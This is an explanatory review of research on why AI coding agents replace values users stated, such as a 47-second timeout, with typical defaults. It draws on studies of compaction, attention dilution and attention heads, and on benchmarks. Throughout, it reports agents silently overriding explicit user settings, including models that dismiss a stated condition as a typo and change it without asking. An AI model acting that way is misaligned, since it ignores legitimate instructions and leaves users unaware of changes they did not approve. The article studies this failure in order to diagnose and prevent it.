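# When AI Agents Replace the Values a User Stated with Typical Ones

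## What it means for a prior to override a stated value

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, like writing and testing code, with little supervision. Users often give an agent exact values, such as a port number, a library version, or a spending limit. Sometimes the agent overrides one of these values, meaning that it later uses a more common value instead, although the user never withdrew the original.

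Suppose a user tells a coding agent to set a 47-second timeout on every request to a supplier's server, because the server sometimes takes 40 seconds to answer. The agent writes 47 in the first file. Two hours later, it adds a second file that calls the same server, and writes 30 there. The code runs, the number looks ordinary to a reviewer, and the tests pass as long as the server is quick. The fault appears only when the server takes more than 30 seconds to answer, and requests that should have succeeded fail.

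Here the stated value is 47, the number the user gave. The typical value is 30, which we suppose this model tends to write when the user gives no number. The typical value comes from a prior, the model's learned expectation of what usually appears in that place.

### What the model learned and what it can read

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then stay fixed while people use it. What the model learned is stored in the weights and is called parametric knowledge. It includes facts, as well as regularities that nobody set out to teach, such as which numbers tend to follow the word "timeout" in code.

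Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, a model computes a probability for each candidate from its weights and its context, the text it can read at that moment. If the context contains 47 and the weights favour 30, researchers call this a context-memory conflict. The user's instruction raises the probability of 47 but may not reduce the probability of 30 to zero. Even if that probability is small, an agent that has to write the value many times may write 30 at least once.

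A model on its own only produces text. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an application that calls a model repeatedly and executes the actions specified in the model's output. The application sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), a list of tools and the user's message. The model may answer with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The application executes the call, appends the result and sends the enlarged text back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and a single user message can lead to dozens of rounds. A session is one continuous piece of work made up of many such rounds.

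The weights do not change during this, so the number 47 can affect a file written two hours later only if it is in the text the application sends with the call that writes the file.

That text has a maximum length, the context window. File contents and test results fill it quickly, so before it overflows the application performs compaction, replacing earlier parts of the session with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. Most agents do this at 90 to 95 percent of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The application often keeps the full transcript in storage, but the agent does not work from it because summarising it afresh for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, would cost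 $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Agents therefore carry the summary forward, and the next compaction summarises the summary.

### Four routes to the same wrong value

The second file contains 30. At least four different things could have happened, and the file looks the same after each of them.

The model's prior may have outweighed the stated value, even though the user's message is still in the context and the model has processed it. The agent might even write in its working notes that the user wants 47 seconds and then produce the more typical 30 a few lines later. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) documents something close to this with altered versions of well-known puzzles. One is the rabbit-breeding puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, with the added condition that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population should stay constant.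 A reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers, rejected the literal meaning, read the condition as temporary infertility and gave the Fibonacci solution.

The model may also have failed to retrieve the 47 from its context. After two hours, 200,000 tokens of test output may separate the user's message from the point where the model writes the number. Earlier experiments that Salle and colleagues review found that models underuse information in the middle of a long context and perform worse as the input grows, even when the relevant information is there. If the message has almost no influence on the number, the model writes what it would have written without the message. There is no sharp line between this and outweighing, since both depend on how much influence the 47 had. The difference still matters when choosing a remedy, because repeating the number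 close to where the agent needs it should help a good deal if the model failed to retrieve it, and perhaps less if the model retrieved it and wrote 30 anyway.

Compaction may have removed the value. The summary might read "client for supplier API finished, retry logic tested, billing module next", with no mention of a timeout. The prior then fills a gap instead of overriding a value the agent can still see. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) uses the term "side constraints" for a class of user requirements that summaries often drop in this way. According to Salle and colleagues, these requirements are vulnerable because an agent can reread its own files but not a rule that existed only in the conversation. The timeout is only partly recoverable, because the number 47 is still in the first file, where the agent may or may not look, but the instruction to use it for every request is gone.

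In the remaining case, the model reads 47 and rejects it as a mistake. It might reason that nobody sets a timeout to 47 seconds and that the user probably meant 30. Jang and colleagues call this pattern Input Distrust: the model dismisses a condition because it assumes a typing error, a mistranslation or faulty input. In one of their examples, the model is told outright that the question is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but it takes that sentence for a typo and solves the Tower of Hanoi. Users do mistype, so suspicion is sometimes reasonable. The harm comes from changing the number silently when the agent could ask the user about it.

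A constraint can be present and still have no effect, and researchers measure retention and compliance separately. Retention is whether the constraint is still in the context after compaction, and compliance is whether the model's output or action obeys it.

### Telling an override from an ordinary slip

Agents also make plain errors, such as writing 74, 470 or 47 milliseconds, that a learned preference for 30 doesn't explain. An override produces a prior-consistent error, which is a wrong output that matches what the same model gives without the instruction. To show that an override occurred, a test needs a baseline without the instruction, an atypical stated value, and a check of whether the model can still repeat that value.

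To get the baseline, an experimenter deletes the sentence about the timeout and runs the same task many times. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for six programming choices in which either option works, such as returning an identifier as a number or as a string. They removed all relevant examples from the project and had four coding agents add a feature. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents picked the same default for each choice. A default this consistent helps identify the source of errors. If uninstructed runs nearly always give 30, and the errors in instructed runs are nearly always 30 too, the prior is the likely source. Errors scattered over 37, 57 and 74 would suggest a different source.

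A 30 can also come from the project's files rather than the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that when every existing file in the project used the opposite of the agents' default, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 runs. An agent that writes 30 when five neighbouring files contain it may just be copying them. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "salience error" for a related case, in which the valid value is present but a competing value that appears more often or more prominently is used instead.

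Stored notes about the user are another source. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant personal memories, such as that the user hates waiting, a trait they expected to lead to lower timeouts and skipped checks. Depending on the model, between 38 and 83 percent of the critical settings moved to a worse value with these memories, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral ones. They had refined the scenarios to provoke the effect, so the figures reflect a stress test, not everyday use. The design still works well for timeout experiments. A careful one needs a baseline in an empty project, which measures the prior, and another in the real project with everything except the user's sentence, including files and memories. If a timeout of 30 appears only in the second, the agent got it from the context.

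The stated value has to be atypical because otherwise obeying it and overriding it produce the same output. If the user asked for 30, the typical value, a file containing 30 wouldn't show which the model had done. A value of 47 distinguishes the two, but the odder the number, the more likely the model is to treat it as a mistake. Giving a plausible reason for the value, like the supplier's slow server, reduces that risk.

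The recall check tests whether the model can still repeat the value. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) copy the conversation at the point of the test. In one copy the model answers the next ordinary request, and in the other it has to restate the rule, so the reminder can't affect the answer they score. Across seven models they recorded 79 failures, and in 70 of them (88.6 percent) the model could still state the rule it had broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, but without it the share was still 27 of 32.

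Asking "which timeout did the user set?" directs the model to the 47, which the coding task did not do. A correct answer therefore shows that the value was available, but leaves open whether the model retrieved it while writing the file. A model can also break a rule it remembers without a prior overriding it. Zhu and Yuan found that, in 50-turn conversations, models restated numerical rules every time but complied only 79.2 percent of the time. All five failures were ordinary counting errors within the answer.

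An investigator who has the exact text sent with each call, plus the model's working, can narrow down the route:

| What happened to 47 | Is it in the text sent to the model? | Can the model repeat it when asked? | What the working may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | Yes | Yes | 47 mentioned, then 30 used |
| Not reached | Yes | Often, because the question points to it | No mention of 47 |
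| Removed by compaction | No | No, unless the agent finds it in a file | No mention of 47 |
| Rejected | Yes | Yes | 47 described as an error |

The last column is the weakest evidence, since a model's written reasoning may omit some of what shaped its output. Reading transcripts after the fact also has limits. Fan and colleagues had language models judge failed runs. On some tests, the judges agreed reasonably well on whether an agent had acted on an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. But their agreement was hardly better than chance on the mechanism, such as a more prominent competitor or an update left unapplied. The researchers therefore built scenarios in which they fixed the mechanism in advance.

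### Changes that only look like overrides

Some sessions end with 30 in the file without an override, since the user may have changed the number. If the user says after an hour that 30 will do, then 30 is the stated value and 47 is out of date. The agent can also misapply such an update. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a common error in tests of function calling, where the model puts a replacement value in the wrong slot. For example, a user might ask for 30 seconds on the health check only, and the agent might apply it to the supplier's requests. The result matches the model's default by coincidence, so an experimenter has to read every later instruction before counting an override.

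A tool may also reject the value. Some services cap timeouts at 30 seconds or offer only 10, 30 and 60, so an agent that tries 47 and gets an error has to do something else. In other cases, software alters the call after the model has written it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports on replays of recorded tool calls on Windows machines. Of 199 sessions containing a call at risk of being altered, 65 contained one that changed before it ran, often by losing a quotation mark. Investigators therefore need both the call the model wrote and the command that ran.

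An agent may also change the value deliberately and tell the user: "The supplier closes connections after 30 seconds, so I used 30 here; tell me if you want 47 anyway." The user may disagree with the decision but can see it and reverse it.

Finally, the product around the model can change a setting by itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered its coding agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium in March 2026, then reversed the change in April after complaints. In the same period, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software then deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every subsequent turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. In both cases, the software caused the worse behaviour users saw, and the model's weights were unchanged.

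### Why the evidence comes in parts

A complete test would place an atypical value early in a long, realistic session, let the agent work through several compactions, log every context, run both baselines and fork the session for a recall check. Few studies come close to this, and many evaluations of agents are not designed to find causes. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, scores task completion by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so wrong values of 30 and 74 would both score zero. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) similarly objects that overall scores for "drift" combine at least two failures, one of which is that the intention is missing from later contexts.

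The more diagnostic studies each cover part of the question. Zhu and colleagues include a baseline with no instruction, but their agents receive the instruction at the start of one small task. In that setting, agents followed a written rule that was given priority over the existing code in 59 of 60 runs. Zhu and Yuan follow a rule over many turns and check whether the model recalls it, but their score records that a rule was broken without showing whether the wrong answer was the model's default. Salle and colleagues run agents on long, realistic tasks through repeated compaction and track whether rules survive, but they don't track whether typical numbers return. Any estimate of how often 47 turns into 30, and of what prevents it, has to combine evidence from studies like these.

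## Theory and studies of model internals

### A contest of odds

Just before an agent writes the timeout, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The relative odds of two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. Raising the score of 47 by 1 relative to 30 multiplies the odds of 47 against 30 by e, about 2.7. Because adding to a score multiplies the odds, we can treat the prior and the user's instruction as two factors, the first favoring 30 and the second favoring 47.

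Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior favours 30 over 47 by 20 to 1 and the context favours 47 by 1,000 to 1. If we ignore all other values, the odds are 1,000/20, or 50 to 1 for 47, and the model writes 47 with probability 50/51, about 0.98. If the agent has to write the timeout in 40 places, and each is an independent draw, it gets all 40 right about 45 percent of the time.

If the context's factor falls from 1,000 to 50 while the prior stays the same, the odds drop to 2.5 to 1 and the probability of 47 drops to 0.71. The chance of 40 correct uses in a row is then one in 700,000.

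The calculation assumes that the application samples tokens according to their probabilities. Some applications always take the most probable token instead. They would get 47 in both cases above, and would get 30 only if the context's factor fell below 20. An agent set up this way can still write 47 in one file and 30 in the next, because both factors depend on the surrounding text.

The 40 uses are also not independent, because each value the agent writes becomes context for the next. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) measured how strongly earlier tokens draw a model toward repeating them, using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They put a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", in front of a prompt about the capital of China. In 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts, the model preferred the right answer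 without the extra sentence, and adding the sentence cut that answer's lead over the distractor (Tokyo in this example) by at least half a logit. The average cut in those cases was 3.86 logits, which divides the odds of the right answer over the distractor by nearly 50.

A stray 30 in a neighbouring file could have a similar effect. If the first wrong value cut the odds of 47 by a factor of only 10, the probability that the next use is correct would fall from 0.98 to 0.83. Correct values similarly make later ones more likely to be correct. Errors should therefore cluster, with many sessions containing none and some containing several.

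Larger models show signs of this feedback too. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a sentence that contradicted a fact they had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the sentence 99.1 percent of the time when it came with the question, but 85.1 percent when the model's own earlier answer was already in the conversation. The second prompt also included the words "new source disagrees", which may explain part of the drop. In that second setup, the odds of adopting the sentence fell by 31 to 40 percent, depending on the model, for each unit increase in the logarithm of the subject's Wikipedia page views. Page views are a rough measure of how often a subject appeared in training data, so this result is consistent with stronger priors needing stronger context to override them.

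### How attention spreads thin

The context's factor depends on how much of the user's message reaches the position where the model is writing. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each token separately.

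An attention head computes a score for each earlier token by comparing it with the current position. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i. The head's output is an average of information from all the tokens, weighted by these numbers. (Models use the same function to turn logits into probabilities.)

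Suppose that in one attention head the token 47 scores 10 above n other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is e^10/(e^10 + n), where e^10 is about 22,000. With 10,000 other tokens the weight is 0.69, and with 100,000 it is 0.18. The weight falls even though the lead is still 10, because the small weights of the other tokens add up.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that some dilution is unavoidable in a softmax transformer with a finite vocabulary. Scores in such a model stay within fixed limits, so every token's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. To keep its share, a token needs a score lead that grows with the logarithm of n, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also derives. In the timeout example, the lead must grow by about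 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in competing tokens.

How soon this matters depends on the size of the lead. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two small Google models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.7. A token's lead can't exceed this gap. The table applies the formula to Gemma 2B's average and maximum, and to the invented lead of 10.

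| Equal competitors | Weight with a lead of 5.7 | Weight with a lead of 10 | Weight with a lead of 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

An average attention head could not single out one token among 1,000, while the sharpest could do it among 100,000. So we can't tell from the proof alone whether a coding agent with 200,000 tokens of context will lose track of a timeout.

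Heads add their outputs to a running total from which the model computes its logits, so a head's direct effect on the log odds is roughly proportional to the weight it gives 47. Dilution reduces that weight, and so reduces the effect. Suppose one head supplied the whole factor of 1,000 in favour of 47 when there were 10,000 competitors, and the other tokens favoured neither value. With 100,000 competitors, the factor would be about 6. If the prior odds were 20 to 1 in favour of 30, the model would then write 30 with probability 0.77.

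Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed dilution directly in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a question. On web search questions, it chose the right document 95.8 percent of the time from 500 documents, but 0.2 percent of the time from 10,000 (about a million tokens). In one late layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the overall size of the output barely changed. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model chose it.

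The researchers then scaled up the attention scores as the collection grew and limited how many documents the model attended to at some layers, which raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to 20.0 percent. A conventional search model built from the same base reached 20.2 percent at that size, down from 95.5 percent at 500 documents. Much of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the search getting harder, and dilution plausibly explains most of the rest. The original model had also trained on only 256 documents at a time. MSA-4B, a larger model trained on much longer contexts, reached 16.0 percent without these changes.

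That comparison points to learned selectivity, which the formula with a fixed lead leaves out. Training on long inputs can teach a model to score irrelevant text much lower, which widens the lead. Competing tokens also differ in their scores. Most of a long test log probably resembles a timeout very little, but other timeouts in the project may score almost as high as the right one. Ten tokens that trail 47 by one point would reduce its weight to 0.21, nearly as much of a reduction as 100,000 tokens that trail it by ten points would cause.

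Real models also have hundreds of heads or more across many layers, so one head can pick up a value that another misses. Some designs avoid part of the problem by applying softmax only to the k highest-scoring tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that the spread of attention then stays bounded however long the context grows. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the 47 in our example would keep a weight of 0.96 at any context length, as long as it was among those 1,000.

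### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Researchers change one part of a model while it runs and see how the answer shifts, to find out which parts favour the context and which favour the prior. Most of them use facts. For example, they tell the model that the capital of Poland is London, ask for the capital, and count how often it answers London (from the context) or Warsaw (from memory).

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, put 62,992 such questions to Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 attention heads. They calculated how much each head's output raised the logit of one answer relative to the other. Some heads, which they called in-context heads, consistently favoured the context's answer, while others, which they called memory heads, favoured the memorised answer.

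They then multiplied the contribution of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed and weakened its effect. Answers from the context rose from 26 to 86 percent, and memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50 percent.

The head was fairly specialised. The words it promoted most were largely geographical, and when Yu and colleagues applied the same adjustment to facts from many domains, both kinds of answer became rarer and the model gave more invalid answers. A head that helps a model recall Warsaw may therefore play no part when an agent replaces a timeout the user stated with a typical one.

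Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found a broader effect when they switched off a small percentage of heads at once in eight open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Switching off heads that worked against memory raised the average share of memorised answers about capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Switching off heads that worked against the context raised the share of context-based answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

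The researchers chose the heads using facts about capitals, but the effect partly carried over to other facts. In GPT-2 XL, the memorised share rose from 42 to 74 percent for official languages and from 42 to 53 percent for continents. At least some of these heads therefore do more than recall capitals.

Later work challenged the idea that a head has a fixed role. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested Gemma-2b with contexts that gave the wrong capital, either in a single sentence or with a whole paragraph supporting it. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the single-sentence version. With the supporting paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered it. For one head, the change in probability went from +0.13 to −0.17.

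Combining interventions also had unpredictable effects. Li and colleagues tried to restore the memorised answer when a paragraph supported a different one. The memorised answer's initial probability was 0.03. Intervening on the best head raised it to 0.12 and on the best three to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it to only 0.14. A head's behaviour depends on its input from earlier layers, so changing one head can alter what a later one does.

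There is also doubt about whether memory heads recall anything. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and strengthened heads that seemed to promote facts. When the prompt contained a true statement, strengthening these heads could make the model less likely to repeat it. The researchers concluded that the heads suppress copying in general, and that the memorised answer becomes more likely because the context's answer becomes less likely. In the timeout example, a head that promotes 30 and a head that suppresses any copied number would both make 30 more likely. The second would also make other wrong numbers more likely, because it weakens 47 against every alternative.

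### A single direction for choosing the source

Heads show where an answer comes from, but a model may also carry a more general signal about which source to use. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to answer the same question in two ways, depending on the instruction. Given a context saying that the capital of France is London, the model should answer London when told to use only the context and Paris when told to ignore it.

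The researchers then copied attention outputs from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer. The answer from the context had a low probability until after layer 24 of 32, so the model seemed to select the source before it retrieved the answer.

They next looked for this choice in the long list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. They found that a single direction, a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers, controlled much of the choice. They then deleted the written instruction and set the model's position along this direction by hand, to +6 for an answer from the context or −6 for an answer from memory. The model gave both answers correctly for 83 percent of questions, compared with 95 percent with the written instructions.

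The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of the model, which had not been trained on this task. It got 73 percent of pairs correct there, far more than written instructions did. It failed completely in the base version, which had no chat training, unless the prompt included examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Some of their tests are closer to the case of user-stated values than the tests about capitals are. For example, the context might redefine 5 as 9, and the model then has to compute (5+1)/2. The usual answer is 3, but the answer under the redefinition is 5. Models did better when they could copy the final answer from the context than when they had to use a redefined number in a calculation. By analogy, an agent might reliably write "47 seconds" but still have trouble converting it for a library that takes the timeout in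 milliseconds.

A direction that can control a choice isn't necessarily what controls it in normal use. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) extends the method to models that read images, but claims only that training found a direction that can shift the model between relying on the image and relying on its prior, not that the original model already used it as a switch. Minder and colleagues have a stronger case because their direction transferred to a model without the special training, but they leave open whether it affects ordinary instruction-following. If it does, an agent's position along that direction just before it writes 30 might show whether the prior outweighed the instruction.

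Models well above 8 billion parameters also seem to settle the conflict in their later layers. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) examined 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters by decoding each layer's state as if it were the last. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The study did not intervene on the models, so it shows when a preference becomes readable but not what caused it.

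### What feed-forward layers contribute

Feed-forward blocks hold much of the information a model stores about a subject. Jin and colleagues disabled these blocks in different parts of GPT-2 XL and found that disabling early blocks had a large effect on the answer, while disabling late ones had little or none. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers. Jin and colleagues inferred that early feed-forward blocks add information to the words in the prompt, and later attention heads extract the answer from it.

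Context can interrupt this process if it arrives early enough. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested models that accept both text and images. The researchers gave each model a false statement about a building, artwork or celebrity, then identified the subject either by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2 percent of the time for named buildings and 83 percent of the time for pictured ones. The gap varied a lot between models and questions, and Gemma-3-27B showed little or none.

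To find the cause, the researchers studied three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. When they blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement, answers shifted strongly towards memory. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from a normal run, with attention still blocked, removed most of the shift. So attention to the statement normally suppresses recall by the feed-forward blocks. When the subject is shown in a picture, the model takes several more layers to identify it, and the suppression comes too late.

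Text-only agents don't have this delay, but the result shows that a stated value can both supply a number to copy and reduce recall of the usual one. If both happen with timeouts, weak attention to the user's message would reduce support for the user's 47 and also increase support for the usual 30.

### Is copying easier to cause than recall?

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) compared shifting models towards recall with shifting them towards copying, using three open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal activity for sentences relevant to a question and for irrelevant ones, then calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to a model's activity as it ran pushed it towards recall, and subtracting it pushed it towards copying.

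A multiplier of 3 was enough to make the model copy, whereas recall needed a multiplier of 30. The copying intervention worked at any of the three prompt positions tested, and the text stayed fluent. The recall intervention worked only at the word the model would otherwise have copied, and it made the output much less fluent.

"Easier" refers to the force required and the side effects, not the success rate. On one set of questions, the best recall settings produced the memorised answer 66, 74 and 25 percent of the time in the three models, while the best copying settings produced the context's answer 34, 46 and 15 percent of the time. The recall tests also started with the model copying a confident false statement, whereas the copying tests started with it ignoring a vague sentence. All prompts told the model to copy an answer from the context if there was one.

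Results from other interventions differ on whether it is easier to steer a model towards the context or towards memory. Yu and colleagues could move Pythia towards the context far more than towards memory, but Jin and colleagues got slightly higher rates for memory, averaged over eight models. The asymmetry may be specific to particular methods and prompts. Even if it is general, we can't infer from it how often agents override stated values, because the strength of the intervention needed to steer a model doesn't measure how often the model drifts without one.

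### From capital cities to timeouts

Most of these experiments test a one-word fact with a short prompt on a small open model. A false sentence or paragraph comes just before the question, with no test logs, tool calls or earlier files in between. The largest model in the intervention studies above has 13 billion parameters. Campregher and colleagues found more specialised heads in the larger of their two models, so the parts identified in small models may not have direct counterparts in the larger models that run agents. Gollapudi and colleagues used long contexts, but the document codes were random, so their model had no typical answer to give instead.

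The experiments also test a different kind of knowledge. Warsaw is the single correct answer to a question about a named country, whereas 30 is a common value in code, and preferring it requires no false belief. In most of the experiments, the context is also false. A model that answers Warsaw after reading that Poland's capital is London has resisted a false claim, while a model that writes 30 after the user asked for 47 has disobeyed a legitimate instruction. A rate measured in the first situation therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in the second.

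Even in these simple tests, the balance between context and memory varies within a single model. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the wording of the question, the share of memorised answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, moved by as much as 95 percentage points. The 20-to-1 prior in the timeout example would likewise differ between a configuration file, a test and a comment.

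Finally, an intervention can prove that part of a model is able to change the answer, but not that this part causes ordinary mistakes. To test that, researchers would need to record the model's internal activity during real coding sessions and compare the moments when it wrote the user's 47 with the moments when it wrote the typical 30. If the prior outweighed the instruction, attention to the user's message should be similar in both cases, and the difference should appear in later layers. If the model failed to retrieve the value, attention to the message should already be weaker in the runs that ended in 30.

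## Short-prompt experiments on stated facts and numbers

The simplest way to test for an override is to state a value in a short prompt, ask a question that depends on it, and compare the answer with the one the same model gives without the value. In a short prompt, compaction can't have removed the value, and there is little other text to affect the answer. If the model still gives its typical answer, either its prior outweighed the stated value or it treated the value as a mistake.

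### Altered values in reference documents

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) ran this test with about 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, first answered from memory, then answered again with a reference document in the prompt. Some documents contained the correct value. In the others, the researchers had altered it by varying amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and shifted years by up to a century. They made slight, significant and comical changes to names, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

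One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the original document gave 30 mg. The model adopted the document's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Models generally adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the expected one. The models that did best overall were also the least likely to adopt wrong values. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus adopted them 30 percent less often than GPT-4o.

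Adoption also fell as the model's confidence in its own answer rose. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer from memory, which they could do for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. They then fitted a straight line for each subject area, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. A 10-point rise in confidence went with a 1-point fall in adoption at the shallowest slope and a 4.5-point fall at the steepest. Well-known and obscure questions differ in other ways too, so confidence may not be the whole cause.

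When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models used the document 79 to 90 percent of the time and kept their own answer only 4 to 7 percent. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, the models adopted the wrong value in 31 percent (Claude Opus) to 63 percent (GPT-3.5) of cases.

Adding four related documents to the prompt made Claude Opus less accurate, reducing its use of a correct document from 90 to 78 percent. Answers from memory rose by 2.5 points, while answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory rose by nearly 10. If only errors that match the model's prior are attributed to it, most of the decline was ordinary error.

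### A claim can be false, but a parameter cannot

Wu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model adopts a wrong value. This makes sense for a drug reference, because a statement such as "The maximum dose is 300 mg" is a claim about the world that may be false, and what a model learned in training can be evidence against it.

The instruction "Use 300 mg as the upper limit in this simulation" sets a parameter to a value the user has chosen. That value can be unwise, dangerous, impossible to apply or mistyped, but it can't be false. If the model has learned that the usual limit is 20 mg, it has a reason to warn the user, but that doesn't justify running the simulation with 20 mg instead.

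The ClashEval pattern may not carry over to parameters. If it did, agents would be most likely to replace a user's setting when it was unusual, which is often when the user had a particular reason for it.

Many requests contain both a claim and a choice. In the timeout example, the user claims that the supplier's server sometimes takes 40 seconds to answer, which the agent could check against the server logs, and chooses a 47-second timeout. If the logs show responses that take 55 seconds, the agent should report them and ask whether to raise the timeout, since the user may prefer to let those requests fail. A request for a particular library version is also a choice, and it rests on the claim that the version exists.

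### Redefined constants and larger models

Redefinition tasks are closer to parameters, because the prompt assigns a new meaning instead of asserting a fact. The best-known one, Redefine, was a winning entry in a public contest for tasks that larger models do worse on, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes its 1,244 items, such as "Redefine π as 462" followed by a question about the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which follows the redefinition, and 3, which follows the usual meaning. In every series of models tested, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in over half of the series the largest did no better than chance.

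McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn conventional meanings more firmly and so rely less on the prompt. Most of their models had not been trained to follow instructions, but such training did not reliably fix the problem. Another winning task asked models to copy sentences exactly, including any errors. In one example, the sentence contained the typo "prios", and correcting it to "priors" was the wrong answer. On this task, inverse scaling was stronger in two series of models that had been further trained on human preferences or highly rated outputs.

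*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar result for code. The prompt starts with a line of Python that swaps two built-in functions, so that "print" returns the length of an object and "len" displays the object. Large models assigned a higher probability to the continuation that would be right in ordinary Python but was wrong after the swap.

Later results on size are less uniform. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave 19 models new values for 15 constants and 16 units of measure. Some new values were close to the real one (π = 4.5), some were far off (π = 500), and some were absurd (π = −10). In other prompts, they swapped one constant for another, such as π for Planck's constant. They then asked for the constant's first digit, a simple calculation, or a calculation with several steps, such as finding the Earth's surface area.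 They called an answer anchored if it would have been right without the redefinition.

The table gives the percentage of anchored answers from three sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, after swaps between constants of very different magnitude. The models wrote free-form answers.

| Question | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| Simple calculation | 27 | 13 | 7 |
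| Several steps | 20 | 33 | 53 |

Larger models anchored more on the hardest questions and less on the simple calculations. Each figure is based on only 15 questions, so one answer changes it by almost 7 percentage points. However, the increase on hard questions also appeared when the questions were multiple choice (20, 73 and 93 percent) and in the Mistral models.

Part of that rise may come from how Stringli and colleagues define anchoring, because a small model that can't work out the Earth's surface area can't give the anchored answer either. On the hardest questions after swaps, the models that did best without a redefinition also anchored most, which fits this explanation. The question is also ambiguous, since redefining π doesn't change the Earth's size. A model that gives the usual figure may have taken the question to be about the planet.

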